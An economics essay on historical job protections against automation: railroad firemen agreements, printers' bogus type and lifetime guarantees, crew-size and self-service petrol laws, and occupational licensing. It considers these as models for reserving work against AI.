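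The arbitrators had set up a joint board to study the consequences, and it reported in January 1966. Its two railroad members and the representative of the engineers' union supported the removal of the firemen. The firemen's representative refused to sign and wrote a dissent. The engineers' support counts against the safety argument, since they had to drive without a fireman, although their union was separate from the firemen's and had its own interests. Neither the board's verdict nor the payment figures show what the dismissed men earned afterwards. This is the most important missing fact about the award, because a man lost little if he soon found work at similar pay but far more than his severance if he never did.

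The railroads told Emergency Board No. 177 that they had saved more than $1 billion in six years by removing these jobs. Separation pay for the men who left, mostly those with the least seniority, came to less than 4% of that. West Coast longshoremen had received a much larger share through their fund. This comparison leaves out the wages that senior firemen kept drawing for work the railroads said they didn't need.

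### The dispute after the award expired

Congress had limited the award to two years, hoping the two sides would use the time to negotiate. According to Leventhal, each side instead focused on whether it would be better off letting the award end than bargaining. The union believed the 1950 agreement would automatically come back into force. When the award ended, the union struck 12 railroads for four days to get the 18,000 jobs back. A federal judge in Georgia fined two union officials $25,000 each, and the railroads' negotiator, J. E. Wolfe, announced that the issue had been "permanently laid to rest" (Time's *Nothing but Trouble*).

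An appeals court ruled in 1967 that the firemen's jobs already cut would not come back, but that the railroads could not use the expired arbitration award to cut more. To change this, either side had to go through the slow procedures of the Railway Labor Act. The senior firemen kept their lifetime rights because the court regarded those rights as permanent, even though the award was temporary.

In 1970 the union was still asking the railroads to restore most of the 18,000 jobs. The railroads calculated that restoring all of them would cost $233 million a year, or about $12,900 per job, on top of the $179 million they were already spending on firemen. The total would have been about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income in 1969. In July the union struck three railroads, and the others threatened to lock out their own workers. Nixon's panel recommended that railroads protect every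 current fireman's job, hire no more firemen, and let the occupation disappear through attrition.

The panel also proposed a new position that combined the work of firemen and brakemen, which had only recently become practical. Until 1969 the two groups belonged to different unions, so any job that one group gave up might go to a rival. That year four of the unions merged into the United Transportation Union, which could trade one group's work against another's.

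The railroads and the union settled on 19 July 1972, in a contract known as the Manning Agreement. It did not require a fireman on any particular freight or yard train, which gave the railroads what they had wanted since 1956. But each railroad had to keep enough firemen to staff passenger trains, fill hostlers' jobs and train as engineers. Railroads had traditionally promoted firemen to engineer, and in 1970 the union had presented figures showing that the loss of firemen had caused a shortage of engineers. The agreement set up a formal training programme, and preparing new engineers became one of the main official reasons to have firemen.

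The union had a good argument that a junior job may be where people learn a senior one, even if a machine has taken over most of its daily tasks. An employer that removes the junior job saves a wage immediately but runs short of experienced staff years later. A training programme solves this problem with far fewer people than a rule requiring a fireman on every diesel locomotive.

Firemen's representatives thought the 1972 agreement had settled the question permanently. In 1985 about 5,000 firemen's jobs were left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*, and the railroads wanted to eliminate them. In June the two sides agreed to go to arbitration if they couldn't settle the question themselves. The union's committees for engineers, conductors and brakemen accepted the deal, but the firemen's committees rejected it 46 to 43, which blocked it for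 everyone.

Emergency Board No. 208 then recommended ending the fireman's job through attrition, as Nixon's panel had 15 years earlier. It called the union's success in keeping firemen for 22 years after the award "a tribute to their bargaining efforts". It also thought the cost of keeping them was making it harder for the railroads to compete with trucks, and so endangering other well-paid railroad jobs. Conrail, a large eastern railroad, had already agreed to end its firemen's jobs through attrition.

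### Type that printers set and threw away

Printers had been trying to keep typesetting work since at least 1872, when newspapers paid them by the piece. The Linotype, a machine that cast lines of type from molten metal, arrived in 1890. Around the same time, newspapers began to share advertisements. One paper's printers set an advertisement in type and pressed it into a cardboard mould. Other papers could then cast a copy from the mould without setting the type again, so only the first paper's printers got any work from the advertisement.

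The International Typographical Union persuaded publishers to let their own printers set these advertisements again anyway. Newspapers hardly ever used the duplicates, known as "bogus", and printers usually melted them down straight away. Writing for the Supreme Court in *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. National Labor Relations Board*, Burton (1953) calls the practice wasteful but explains how it had become part of the trade. Printers set bogus at their normal pay during slack periods, within a time limit of four days to three weeks. It took up 2% to 5% of their time. In the 1940s it cost the Rochester Democrat & Chronicle over $5,000 a year, the Chicago Herald-American about $50,000 and the New York Times about $150,000.

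Those figures may understate the cost a little, because bogus also affected hiring. When duplicates piled up, a paper could not cut its workforce or turn away suitable extra printers who applied for work. But some publishers benefited from bogus, because those who had set the original advertisement preferred their competitors to have similar costs.

Publishers had a chance to end bogus type in 1947, when Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted unions. The House of Representatives wanted to ban any demand for more workers than an employer reasonably required. Senator Robert Taft, one of the act's two sponsors, also disliked featherbedding, but he thought this ban would be almost impossible to apply because courts would have to decide how many workers were enough in hundreds of industries. The final law therefore banned only demands for payment "for services which are not performed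 or not to be performed". As an example of a banned demand, Taft described a union that insists on ten musicians where there is room for six and demands pay for the other four.

An association representing more than 800 newspaper publishers filed a complaint against the union that November. The Supreme Court rejected it in March 1953, in *American Newspaper Publishers Ass'n v. National Labor Relations Board*. The Court reasoned that the printers had performed a service because they actually set the type, and that the law left it to employers and unions to decide whether the service was worth paying for. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in his dissent that he could not see how setting type only to throw it away was a service to the newspaper.

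The majority's reading follows the words of the law more closely, but it led to an odd result. A union could lawfully demand an hour's pay for useless work, but it risked breaking the law if it demanded the same pay and let its members go home. The second arrangement would have cost the newspaper no more and wasted nobody's time. Taft's problem would also arise under a law that reserved jobs for humans, because an inspector can check whether a person did a task much more easily than whether anyone needed it done.

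### Lifetime jobs for New York's printers

New York's printers belonged to Typographical Union No. 6, known as Big Six, and publishers were wary of them after a 114-day newspaper strike in 1962–63. The Times had first aimed to move to computerised typesetting in 1964. In 1965 the city's papers bargained away the right to introduce new forms of automation, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019).

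Around this time the New York Post spent weeks trying to install a typesetting computer. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports that the union's leader, Bertram Powers, asked for half the wage savings. The publisher, Dorothy Schiff, refused to pay anything while the paper's finances were weak, and got rid of the computer. Since the Post would have kept the other half of the savings, both sides may have been worse off without a deal. Her journalists had reason to worry too, because they would lose their jobs along with the printers if the paper closed.

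The union's power to refuse automation was worth much less by 1974. History of Information, a reference website, quotes an account of how Powers disguised himself as an apprentice in September 1973 and visited a trade show. He asked a salesman about a new typesetting machine and learned that it could make union printers irrelevant. In May 1974 the Daily News printed two million papers a day while its printers were out. (The account calls this a strike, but the archive listing in the Tamiment Library's *New York Daily News Printers Locked Out* describes it as a lockout.)

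On 29 July 1974, the two sides agreed that publishers could automate typesetting and that 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes would have guaranteed jobs, 810 of them at the Times (History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*). The contract ran for eleven years, but Powers had obtained guaranteed lifetime employment. Members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*, which predicted that it would radically shrink the union local. By comparison, more than a third of West Coast longshoremen had voted against their own agreement in 1960. The printers had just seen that a newspaper could come out without them, which probably explains much of the difference.

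The publishers may have given so much to people they could almost do without because they still had no agreement that let them use the new machines in normal conditions, and another long strike would have been expensive. A guarantee for a closed list of people also gets cheaper every year as they leave. If 5% of the 1,785 had left each year, for example, about 1,070 would have remained in 1984, 640 in 1994 and 380 in 2004. The actual numbers depended on the printers' ages and on any later offers to leave early. A man who was 30 when he joined the list would have turned 65 in 2009, so the last of them could have stayed for 35 years, but only a few were likely to.

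The Times took four years to use its new right in full. It last used Linotype machines for the issue of 2 July 1978 and changed to photographic typesetting the next day. Other papers made similar deals. The Washington Post employed about 1,000 printers in 1974 and signed its first contract with a lifetime job guarantee that year, according to the American Postal Workers Union (APWU, 2003).

The guarantee protected the printers' income better than it protected their trade. Much of a Linotype operator's knowledge was useless on the new equipment. In an interview that Labor Arts quotes, Powers described the old union composing room, where printers set the type, as "much more orderly, much better atmosphere, freer" than a non-union one. No new printers replaced those on the list, so this way of working ended as they left. The International Typographical Union, founded in 1852, merged into the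 Communications Workers of America in 1987.

### Protecting people and protecting posts

The printers' contract protected 1,785 people, so its cost fell whenever one of them retired, and the publishers had less to gain each year from attacking it. The diesel agreements protected a fireman's job on every locomotive. The railroads had to replace each fireman who retired, and their costs under the rule rose with every diesel they bought.

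Other differences between the two disputes make the comparison less reliable. The railroad dispute was national and could stop the country's freight, so presidents and Congress kept intervening. The printers negotiated with a few publishers in one city, when the machines were ready. But the same difference appears within the 1963 railroad award, where these conditions were the same for everyone. Men with more than ten years' service kept their rights when the award expired, and the railroads did not try to remove those rights, but the two sides went on fighting over the posts themselves in 1966, 1970 and 1985.

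New York's newspapers had a contract with the pressmen, who ran the printing presses, that required a certain number of men for each unit of a press. In 1978 the publishers tried to change this rule, and a strike closed all three of the city's main papers. Under the outline settlement, the pressmen kept the principle of staffing by press unit and, as on the railroads, current workers kept their jobs, but the publishers did not have to replace people who left.

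Bogus type is a counterexample. The rule protected work for whoever was employed as a printer, and it lasted for decades even though publishers challenged it in court. It was also cheap, taking up 2% to 5% of printers' time, mostly in slack periods. Publishers therefore had little reason to face a long strike over it, and some even preferred to keep it. The firemen's rule also caused little trouble while diesels were rare. Protection for a post can therefore last if its cost stays low, but that is hard to ensure when the machine that could do the work keeps getting better or cheaper.

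Protection for people can also fail to shrink over time. New York's dock guarantee at first allowed new people to keep qualifying, and it lasted beyond the generation it was meant for. The printers' guarantee, by contrast, covered a fixed number of people in July 1974.

The 1972 railroad settlement did more for newcomers than the printers' contract, because railroads had to keep enough firemen in training to fill future engineer jobs. A young man could still start as a fireman and later drive the train. This worked because the railroads still needed engineers, whereas a newspaper that kept taking on apprentice typesetters after 1978 would have been training them for a trade it no longer used.

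## Staffing levels required by law for trains and petrol stations

The firemen's jobs depended mainly on contracts, which the railroads could renegotiate. Many states also had full-crew laws, which set how many crew members a train had to carry. Such a law has no expiry date, and an employer who wants it repealed has to persuade a legislature or the voters instead of a union.

In 1907 Arkansas passed a law requiring freight trains of 25 cars or more to carry an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen, whether or not the train had automatic couplers and air brakes. Those two inventions had taken over much of the work of brakemen, who used to walk along the roofs of moving cars to set the brakes by hand. The legislators evidently expected railroads to argue that the equipment made the men unnecessary, and they ruled that argument out in advance. The US Supreme Court upheld the law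 in 1911 and again in 1968.

Full-crew laws became a bigger obstacle for the railroads after the arbitration award of 1963, which allowed them to run trains without a fireman, because some states still required one. The railroads campaigned against the laws, and voters set them aside in California in 1964 (Proposition 17) and in Washington in 1966 (Initiative 233). Some legislatures repealed theirs without a popular vote.

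### What smaller crews saved

Average train crews fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Most of the jobs cut were in the caboose, a car at the back of the train where two or three crew members watched for trouble. Electronic devices could do this by the 1970s, but unions and labour laws kept the larger crews in place until well into the 1980s.

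Bitzan and Keeler (2003), in *Productivity growth and some of its determinants*, estimate how much railroads saved by getting rid of cabooses and the crew members who went with them. Using the accounts of the largest American freight railroads from 1983 to 1997, they fit an equation that predicts a railroad's costs from its traffic, the prices it paid and other conditions, including the share of train miles run with a caboose. They find that the change cut costs by 5% to 8% in 1997, or $2 billion to $3.3 billion a year for the industry. They also cite an earlier accounting estimate by Martland of $3.3 billion a year by 1995.

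Both figures combine the effects of several changes made at the same time. Crews had traditionally earned a full day's pay for every 100 miles, which a fast train could cover in two hours. Railroads relaxed this rule in the same years that they dropped the caboose. Bitzan and Keeler use the caboose's removal to represent all these changes, and Martland also counts the longer distances that crews began to cover. Some of the saving would therefore have been possible with a crew of five.

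Still, the estimates give a sense of scale. If removing two or three people from each train saved the industry $2 billion to $3.3 billion a year in 1997 prices, each position accounted for roughly $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion of that. A federal rule now covers one of the two remaining positions.

### The federal two-person rule

A modern freight train has an engineer, who drives it, and a conductor, who is in charge of the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. In July 2013 a train with a single crew member derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and its cargo of crude oil exploded and killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates safety on American railroads, proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016. It dropped the proposal in 2019 for lack of evidence and also tried to override state crew laws. An appeals court threw out that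 decision in 2021. The FRA revived its proposal in 2022, and more than 98.5% of about 13,500 public comments supported it.

The final rule took effect in June 2024. It requires two people on board by default, but small and regional railroads that had already run one-person trains for at least two years may continue to do so, even with hazardous cargo. This exemption grandfathers employers rather than workers. These railroads can also start new one-person services if they notify the FRA and carry nothing hazardous. They must fit an alerter, which sounds an alarm and then stops the train if the engineer does not respond.

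The largest railroads, known as Class I, need the FRA's permission to run a train with one person. They have to submit a risk assessment and show that one person would be at least as safe as two. The agency takes comments for 60 days and normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. In principle, technology that made one person as safe as two could therefore end this reservation. The railroads call the standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", but the Eleventh Circuit found that they had not supported this claim.

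The court upheld the rule on 11 August 2026 by two votes to one. The Trump administration had defended the rule even though the Biden administration wrote it, and the engineers' union BLET thanked Trump's officials. In May a House committee had voted 54 to 11 to put a two-person requirement into a transport bill. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reports that Trump backed the measure while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections. Putting the requirement into law would make it harder to remove, because a later administration can withdraw a regulation but only Congress can repeal a statute. *Senate Manages to Fumble Punting on Extension of Rail & Transit* (Jeans-Gail, 2026) reports that the bill was still unfinished in August, when the Senate passed an extension of existing transport law to 11 December.

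The FRA estimates that its rule will cost $6.6 million over ten years, far less than earlier crew cuts saved. Most of that is the cost of applying for exceptions and keeping them. The FRA reasoned that the rule would cost the Class I railroads nothing, because they all already run main-line trains with at least two people. It left out the savings they might have made by moving to one person, and such lost savings are the main cost of any job reservation.

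The judges disagreed about this omission. The majority thought the lost savings were speculative because a railroad could apply for permission to use one person. It also noted that the FRA's 2016 analysis had included labour costs, which came to only about $2 million over ten years after exceptions. Judge Elizabeth Branch, who dissented, thought it unreasonable to estimate the costs of a staffing rule without counting staff. Her economic argument is stronger, whatever the law requires. The more jobs the rule saves, the more it costs. It will save few jobs and cost little if the big railroads would have kept two people anyway, but it will cost billions if it stops them from removing tens of thousands of conductors over the coming decades.

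### Is a second person safer?

The FRA said in 2016 that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe than larger ones. It still had none in 2024, when it said it could not estimate the rule's benefits in dollars.

The accidents that prompted the rule give mixed evidence on whether larger crews make trains safer. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. At Casselton, North Dakota, an oil train hit a derailed grain train. The crew's quick action limited the fire, which supports having more people on board. But the trains collided even though one carried two people and the other three.

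The FRA also pointed to a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. This is weak support for the rule, because nearly all large freight trains had at least two people on board throughout those years, so the increase doesn't show whether one-person crews would make more mistakes. The six research reports the agency cites cover how engineers and conductors share mental work, get tired and cope with new equipment, and none establishes that trains with one-person crews crash more often.

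Researchers could get better data by comparing accidents per mile on similar routes with one and two people on board, using the small railroads that already run one-person trains. But serious accidents are so rare that small railroads might take decades to cover enough miles. The rule also makes evidence slower to collect by keeping one-person trains off the busiest lines, although any railroad that gets permission to run them must report its safety record every year.

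Europe's one-person crews show that one person can run a freight train, but most freight trains there are less than half a mile long, while some American ones are nearly three miles long. If a three-mile train stops across a road, someone may have to walk a long way to uncouple it and let an ambulance through, and the engineer cannot easily leave the cab to do it.

The best evidence for keeping the conductor is testimony such as that of a former engineer, who told the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) that a small child on the track had ignored the horn and bell, and that his conductor ran out onto the front of the engine and waved the child away. The FRA also counts eight of the conductor's safety tasks that automatic systems for preventing collisions and speeding do not perform. Testimony like the engineer's shows that a second person is sometimes useful, but it cannot show how often,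 or whether railroads would save more lives by spending the same money on level crossings.

### Why two states banned self-service petrol

In 1949, when petrol in New Jersey cost 21.9 cents a gallon, a station owner planned to sell it for 18.9 cents to drivers who filled their own tanks. The state legislature responded by banning self-service. Econlife (2026) argues that the law, officially a safety measure, was really meant to stop him. If so, it primarily benefited competing station owners, and the attendants' jobs were a side effect.

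Oregon followed in 1951. Its statute listed many reasons for the ban, including the risk of fire and the difficulty that old and disabled drivers would have at the pump. The list later came to include unemployment, particularly among young people, which makes Oregon's ban one of the few US staffing laws with jobs among its stated purposes. Brazil banned self-service nationwide in 2000, and the ban's sponsor defended it as a way to save attendants' jobs. Vitor Melo, an economist who has studied Oregon's law, writes for the Cato Institute that billions of people live in countries with such bans.

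Bans on self-service petrol are much harder to defend on safety grounds now that drivers in 48 US states have filled their own tanks for decades, though the worry was reasonable when self-service was new. *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000) counts 23 states with bans in 1968. By 1992 only New Jersey and Oregon still had them, and self-service made up nearly 80% of the petrol sold nationwide.

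Oregon then allowed self-service in stages. It began with nights in rural areas, where stations had trouble paying someone to wait for a few customers. In 2018 it allowed self-service at all hours in counties with fewer than 40,000 people, and in August 2023 it extended the right to the whole state. In the more populous counties, however, stations must still keep attendants at no fewer than half of their pumps and charge the same price at attended and self-service pumps. Drivers there save nothing by pumping their own fuel, which helps keep customers at the attendants' pumps. Rinehart describes a similar compromise in Rhode Island, where supermarkets must staff one checkout for every three self-service ones.

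### Prices with and without attendants

Johnson and Romeo study how prices and the kinds of station that survived changed as self-service spread. They use the other states to predict how much self-service New Jersey and Oregon would have had without their bans. They find that the bans slowed the spread of stations with convenience stores. One cashier can sell snacks and take payment for petrol, but this is less profitable if the station must also pay an attendant to pump it. The study's main weakness is that only two states still had bans, so anything else unusual about them, such as taxes or land prices, could be mistaken for an effect of the law.

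Oregon's change in 2018 allowed a better test. *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices* (Melo, 2024) compares prices in the small counties that gained self-service with those in the counties that did not, before and after the change. If prices in both groups would otherwise have moved together, any new gap between them is the effect of the law. Melo uses daily prices from 2016 to 2019 that drivers reported to GasBuddy, and adjusts for unemployment, poverty and income, according to Reason's *Study*, a magazine article about his work. Prices fell by 4.4 cents a gallon in the affected counties. An abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Poor New Jersey the benefits of self-service gasoline* (2022), puts the saving at about $90 a year for a household with three drivers.

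Melo's design accounts for differences between states, but his results come from thinly populated counties. An attendant at a quiet rural station serves few cars, so his wage adds more to the cost of each gallon than it would at a busy station outside Newark. That suggests a smaller effect in New Jersey. However, some Oregon stations may have kept their attendants after 2018, in which case the average understates the effect at stations that switched to self-service.

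Neither study tracks what happened to the attendants. There seems to be no comparable research on how many lost their jobs as Oregon loosened its law, what they did next, or how pay changed for those who stayed. This gap is serious because Oregon offers a rare chance to study a legal reservation ending in stages, starting in some counties before others.

### What drivers pay for each attendant's job

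A rough calculation for New Jersey uses Melo's 4.4 cents a gallon as the price effect. It assumes, in round numbers, that drivers buy about 4 billion gallons of petrol a year and that stations employ about 10,000 attendants. The number of attendants is much less certain than the amount of petrol. On these figures, drivers pay an extra $0.044 × 4 billion, or $176 million a year, which comes to $17,600 a year for each job.

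| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price effect per gallon | 2.2 cents | 4.4 cents | 4.4 cents |
| Gallons sold a year | 4 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| Extra cost to drivers | $88 million | $176 million | $176 million |
| Jobs the ban keeps | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per job per year | $5,900 | $17,600 | $35,200 |

The low case assumes more attendants. It also halves the price effect, because New Jersey's stations are busier than those in rural Oregon. The high case assumes the ban keeps only 5,000 jobs, because without it some stations would still offer full service and others would open shops and hire cashiers, as Johnson and Romeo's findings suggest.

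At about $16 an hour, a full-time attendant earns roughly $33,000 a year. In the middle case, drivers pay a little over half of that wage through higher prices. If stations passed on the whole wage of 10,000 full-time attendants, petrol would cost about 8 cents more per gallon. Station owners may absorb part of the difference, and many attendants probably work part-time. In return for the higher price, drivers can stay in the car.

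Without the ban, an attendant who could find similar work in a shop or warehouse might lose only a few months' wages, once, whereas drivers pay for it every year. The ban would look much more reasonable if machines had taken those jobs too.

Because the ban protects positions, stations still have to hire beginners more than 75 years after the law passed. But it does nothing to raise pay or help the work lead to other jobs.

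### Why New Jersey keeps its ban

Melo's figure of $90 for three drivers comes to $30 each a year, or about 58 cents a week. A driver would lose more by spending an afternoon lobbying for repeal than he would gain from it in several years. He also never sees the charge, because it is part of a price that moves by more than 4 cents for many other reasons. Econlife notes that crude oil makes up about half of the price and that New Jersey's petrol is not among the most expensive in the country.

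Full-crew laws also cost the average voter very little. But the cost fell first on a few large railroads, which could each save millions from repeal and so had good reason to pay for a referendum campaign. No single driver in New Jersey would save enough from repealing the state's ban on self-service petrol to do the same.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the cost was spread just as thinly in the 21 states that dropped their bans between 1968 and 1992. New Jersey's drivers also seem to like being served. The Econlife writer, who lives there, says she and many others are fond of the law. Most of them have never had to fill a tank in their own state, and drivers notice an attendant, whereas they never noticed the third brakeman on a freight train.

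Station owners, whom the 1949 law originally protected, have since changed sides. In 2022, when stations were short of staff, their trade association supported a bill to allow self-service alongside attendants, but the bill failed. *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (Knee Regulatory Research Center, May 2026) described the ban as unlikely to change in the foreseeable future.

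## What occupational licensing does for workers and customers

An occupational licence limits who may do a kind of work for pay. Unlike New Jersey's petrol law, which obliges stations to hire attendants for as long as they sell petrol, it doesn't require anyone to hire, and customers can still buy as much or as little of the work as they like. But licences already exist and cover far more people than any staffing rule, so a government that wanted to keep AI out of an occupation might well start with them.

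### How a licence reserves work

A licensing law defines a practice, such as surveying land or giving legal advice, and sets the requirements people must meet before they may do it for pay. A board then licenses applicants and pursues anyone who works without a license. The requirements vary widely. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, contrast truck drivers, who need a medical exam, a knowledge test and a road test, with electricians, who need several years of classes and apprenticeship.

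Members of a profession often hold most of the seats on its licensing board. They understand the work, but they also earn more when fewer people compete with them. The legal scholar Rebecca Allensworth, whose 2025 book was discussed on Freakonomics Radio, calls the boards "a thicket of self-dealing and ineptitude" and argues that they keep bad workers in their jobs and good ones out.

The official reason for licensing, to protect the public, deserves to be taken seriously. If customers cannot tell a trained electrician from an untrained one, they will pay both the same, and the trained one never earns back the cost of the course. Too few people then train, even though customers would pay extra for a trained electrician. Requiring everyone to train solves this problem. A licence can also protect people who never hired the worker, such as pedestrians passing a building site. Conversable Economist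 (2026), a blog by the managing editor of an economics journal, approves of training requirements for doctors, nurses and dentists. It also warns that licensing laws attract support both from people who worry about harm and from practitioners who want less competition.

Both customer safety and practitioners' interest in limiting competition have influenced American licensing law. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) traces the rules for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. States tended to license work earlier where a mistake could seriously harm a customer, but they were also more likely to regulate an occupation when immigration brought it more competition. In nine large occupations, the chance of regulation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of practitioners founding a state association.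 AI also competes with practitioners, so it will probably lead more of them to ask for protection. Some states have already limited its use in therapy and nursing.

Carollo and colleagues estimate that licensing laws covered about 5% of the workforce in 1950 and now cover over 20%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* gives the share of workers in each occupational group who hold a licence.

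| Occupations | Workers (millions) | Share with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Health practitioners and technicians | 10.4 | 71.3% |
| Legal | 1.9 | 59.8% |
| Education, training and libraries | 9.5 | 48.3% |
| Business and financial operations | 10.2 | 17.3% |
| Transport and moving materials | 11.9 | 15.6% |
| Sales | 14.2 | 14.7% |
| Office and administrative support | 16.4 | 8.9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 6.7 | 6.4% |
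| All occupations | 163.5 | 21.6% |

Health practitioners and educators make up about a third of all licence holders. Only about 8% of office and computing workers have a licence, and AI can already do much of their work. Licensing all of them would raise the share of all workers with a licence to about 35%, still below the 40% that Gates gave as his upper limit for reserved jobs. But most of these licences would be hard to justify on safety grounds, because errors such as a misfiled invoice rarely hurt anyone.

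### Pay and the number of workers

Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2010, using a national Gallup survey, that having a licence was associated with about 15% higher pay, roughly the same as union membership. More recent estimates are often lower. Blair and Chung (2018), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, put most of them between 6% and 15%, with those based on the newest and best data towards the bottom of that range. Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, find a pay gap of 6% to 19%, depending on the method.

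These comparisons have an obvious weakness. Someone who can finish a demanding course might have earned more than average without a licence too.

Kleiner and Soltas avoid this problem by comparing states with different licensing rules. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, but Wisconsin does not. For each occupation in each state, they calculate the share of workers who said in a large government survey that they held a licence. They then look at pay and employment where that share is unusually high for both the occupation and the state. Licensing every worker in a previously unlicensed occupation raises average wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and reduces the number of workers by 29%.

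Suppose 100 people work in an occupation and earn $40,000 each. Taken at face value, those estimates mean licensing would leave 71 of them working in it, earning about $47,400 each. Total pay would fall from $4 million to about $3.4 million, and customers would get about 27% fewer hours of work.

Blair and Chung find that licensing reduces the number of workers in an occupation by 17% to 27%. They compare counties on either side of state borders, where local economies are likely to be similar, and count an occupation as licensed if at least half its workers in the state report having a licence. They measure each occupation's employment in a county relative to the number of schoolteachers, the most common occupation in their data. The reduction in workers is larger for white workers than for black workers. Their earlier research found that a licence can serve as a signal to employers, particularly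 for women and minorities, which may offset some of the barrier for black workers.

The border comparison could exaggerate the loss. If a licensing law leads an optician to take a job across the state line, one county loses a worker and the other gains one, so the gap between them grows by two. The border data also come from only 17 states and the District of Columbia. Kleiner and Soltas use the whole country but have to assume that it is more or less arbitrary which states license an occupation. Carollo and colleagues found that before 1940, states with more practitioners of an occupation tended to license it sooner. If occupations started out larger in the states that licensed them, the comparison between states understates how much licensing shrank them.

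Despite these problems, both methods suggest that licensing shrinks an occupation by roughly a fifth or a quarter, which is a poor result for a policy meant to keep people in work. But in these studies the alternative to a licensed worker was usually an unlicensed one. If the alternative were a machine, licensing might keep 71 people in an occupation that would otherwise employ 20. Existing estimates of licensing's effect on employment don't show whether it would, because until recently machines could not do most licensed work.

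### What customers get for the higher price

Licensing raises the price of a service by 3% to 13%, according to an encyclopedia article by the economist Edward Timmons that Econlib quotes. The higher price may be worth paying if the service improves enough.

Kleiner and Soltas infer how much customers value the improvement in the service from how much they keep buying after the price rises. They estimate that for every $10 licensing adds to the price, customers value the service about $8 more, so they lose a little. Workers lose more, because their wage increase covers only about 60% of the cost of the required training. Licensing reduces the total value that workers and customers get from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bear 70% of that loss.

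These figures apply only to occupations that some states license and others don't. Every state licenses doctors and lawyers, so there are no unlicensed ones to compare them with. Kleiner and Soltas find that customers value licensing more in occupations that more states license. If that pattern extends to universally licensed occupations, licensing raises what customers will pay in them by about 50%, enough to make it worthwhile overall. That conclusion goes beyond their data, but it is a good reason not to assume that licensing surgeons has the same effects as licensing opticians. Their method also leaves out harm to bystanders. Counting it would strengthen the case for licensing in construction, for example.

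A justified licence can still keep out too many people. Conversable Economist quotes figures on American doctors from Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson. Between 1980 and 2025, the US population grew by 50% and the number of people over 64 by 140%, but first-year places at schools awarding the traditional medical degree grew by only 34%. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for every place. The United States has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The count of places overstates the shortage because it leaves out schools of osteopathic medicine, whose graduates can also become doctors, but this does not affect the comparison with other countries.

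Studies that measure quality directly have mixed results. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists many of them. One found that fewer mothers died in childbirth where midwives had to be licensed. Another, by John Barrios, found no effect from requiring accountants to complete 150 hours of college credit. A third found that stricter rules for teachers were associated with lower scores on a college entrance test. The institute, a law firm that sues to overturn licensing rules, concludes in *Across Occupations, Research Finds Licensing Benefits Few but Costs Many* that licensing does little for quality or safety, though it concedes that there is comparatively little research on this.

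The findings on midwives and accountants are compatible, because early midwifery laws set a basic standard for dangerous work, while the accountants' rule added more education to a profession that already had an exam. Barrios also measured quality by how quickly accountants were promoted and how long they stayed with a firm, which might miss errors that only a client would notice. The first requirements probably do more good than later ones, which would also explain why many licences seem to require too much in practice even where some licensing seems justified in principle.

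### Workers already in the trade and those who come later

When a state starts to license an occupation, it usually exempts people who already do the work from the new requirements. This grandfathering makes the law easier to pass. Existing workers gain from reduced competition without paying for the training, and Kleiner and Soltas note that the costs fall on people who enter later. They think this helps explain why existing workers often support licensing even though it makes workers as a whole worse off.

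The benefit to existing workers builds slowly. Suppose 4% of the 100 workers in the earlier example leave each year, and the new requirements reduce recruitment from four people a year to just under three. The occupation would shrink to about 90 workers after ten years, 84 after twenty, and eventually 71. Nobody would lose a job, and pay would rise as workers became scarcer.

*Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering on Labor Market Outcomes* (2016), by Suyoun Han and Kleiner, covers 13 universally licensed occupations over 75 years. Han and Kleiner found that the longer a licensing law had been in force, the more grandfathered and continuing workers earned. Hours worked also rose with the age of the law, while participation in the labour market fell moderately. Results varied considerably between occupations. Much else changed over those 75 years, so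 the findings are better evidence that the gains build up over time than of their exact size.

The New York printers' guarantee ended as the people on its list left. With this kind of grandfathering, by contrast, a licensing law exempts current workers from its requirements, but the licence, the higher price and the barrier to newcomers all remain after those workers retire. A government that wanted a transitional reservation would therefore have to give the licence an end date, which licensing laws rarely include.

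Grandfathering is also hard to reconcile with the safety argument. If untrained practitioners are dangerous, exempting those already working leaves customers at risk for another generation. Legislators can reply that years of experience may be as good as a course, and that dismissing thousands of workers at once would leave customers with nobody to hire. Either way, a study that compares quality just before and after a new licensing law may find little change, because most of the workers are the same.

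Many of the newcomers will have lost jobs elsewhere. A call-centre worker displaced by AI will find it easier to become a dental assistant in Wisconsin than in Minnesota. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, which uses survey data from 2015 to 2022, finds that licensing makes workers significantly less likely to enter an occupation, largely because of fees and minimum requirements for age and education. Blair and Chung also cite an estimate that licences valid in only one state reduce workers' moves between states by 36%, while national licences have no such effect.

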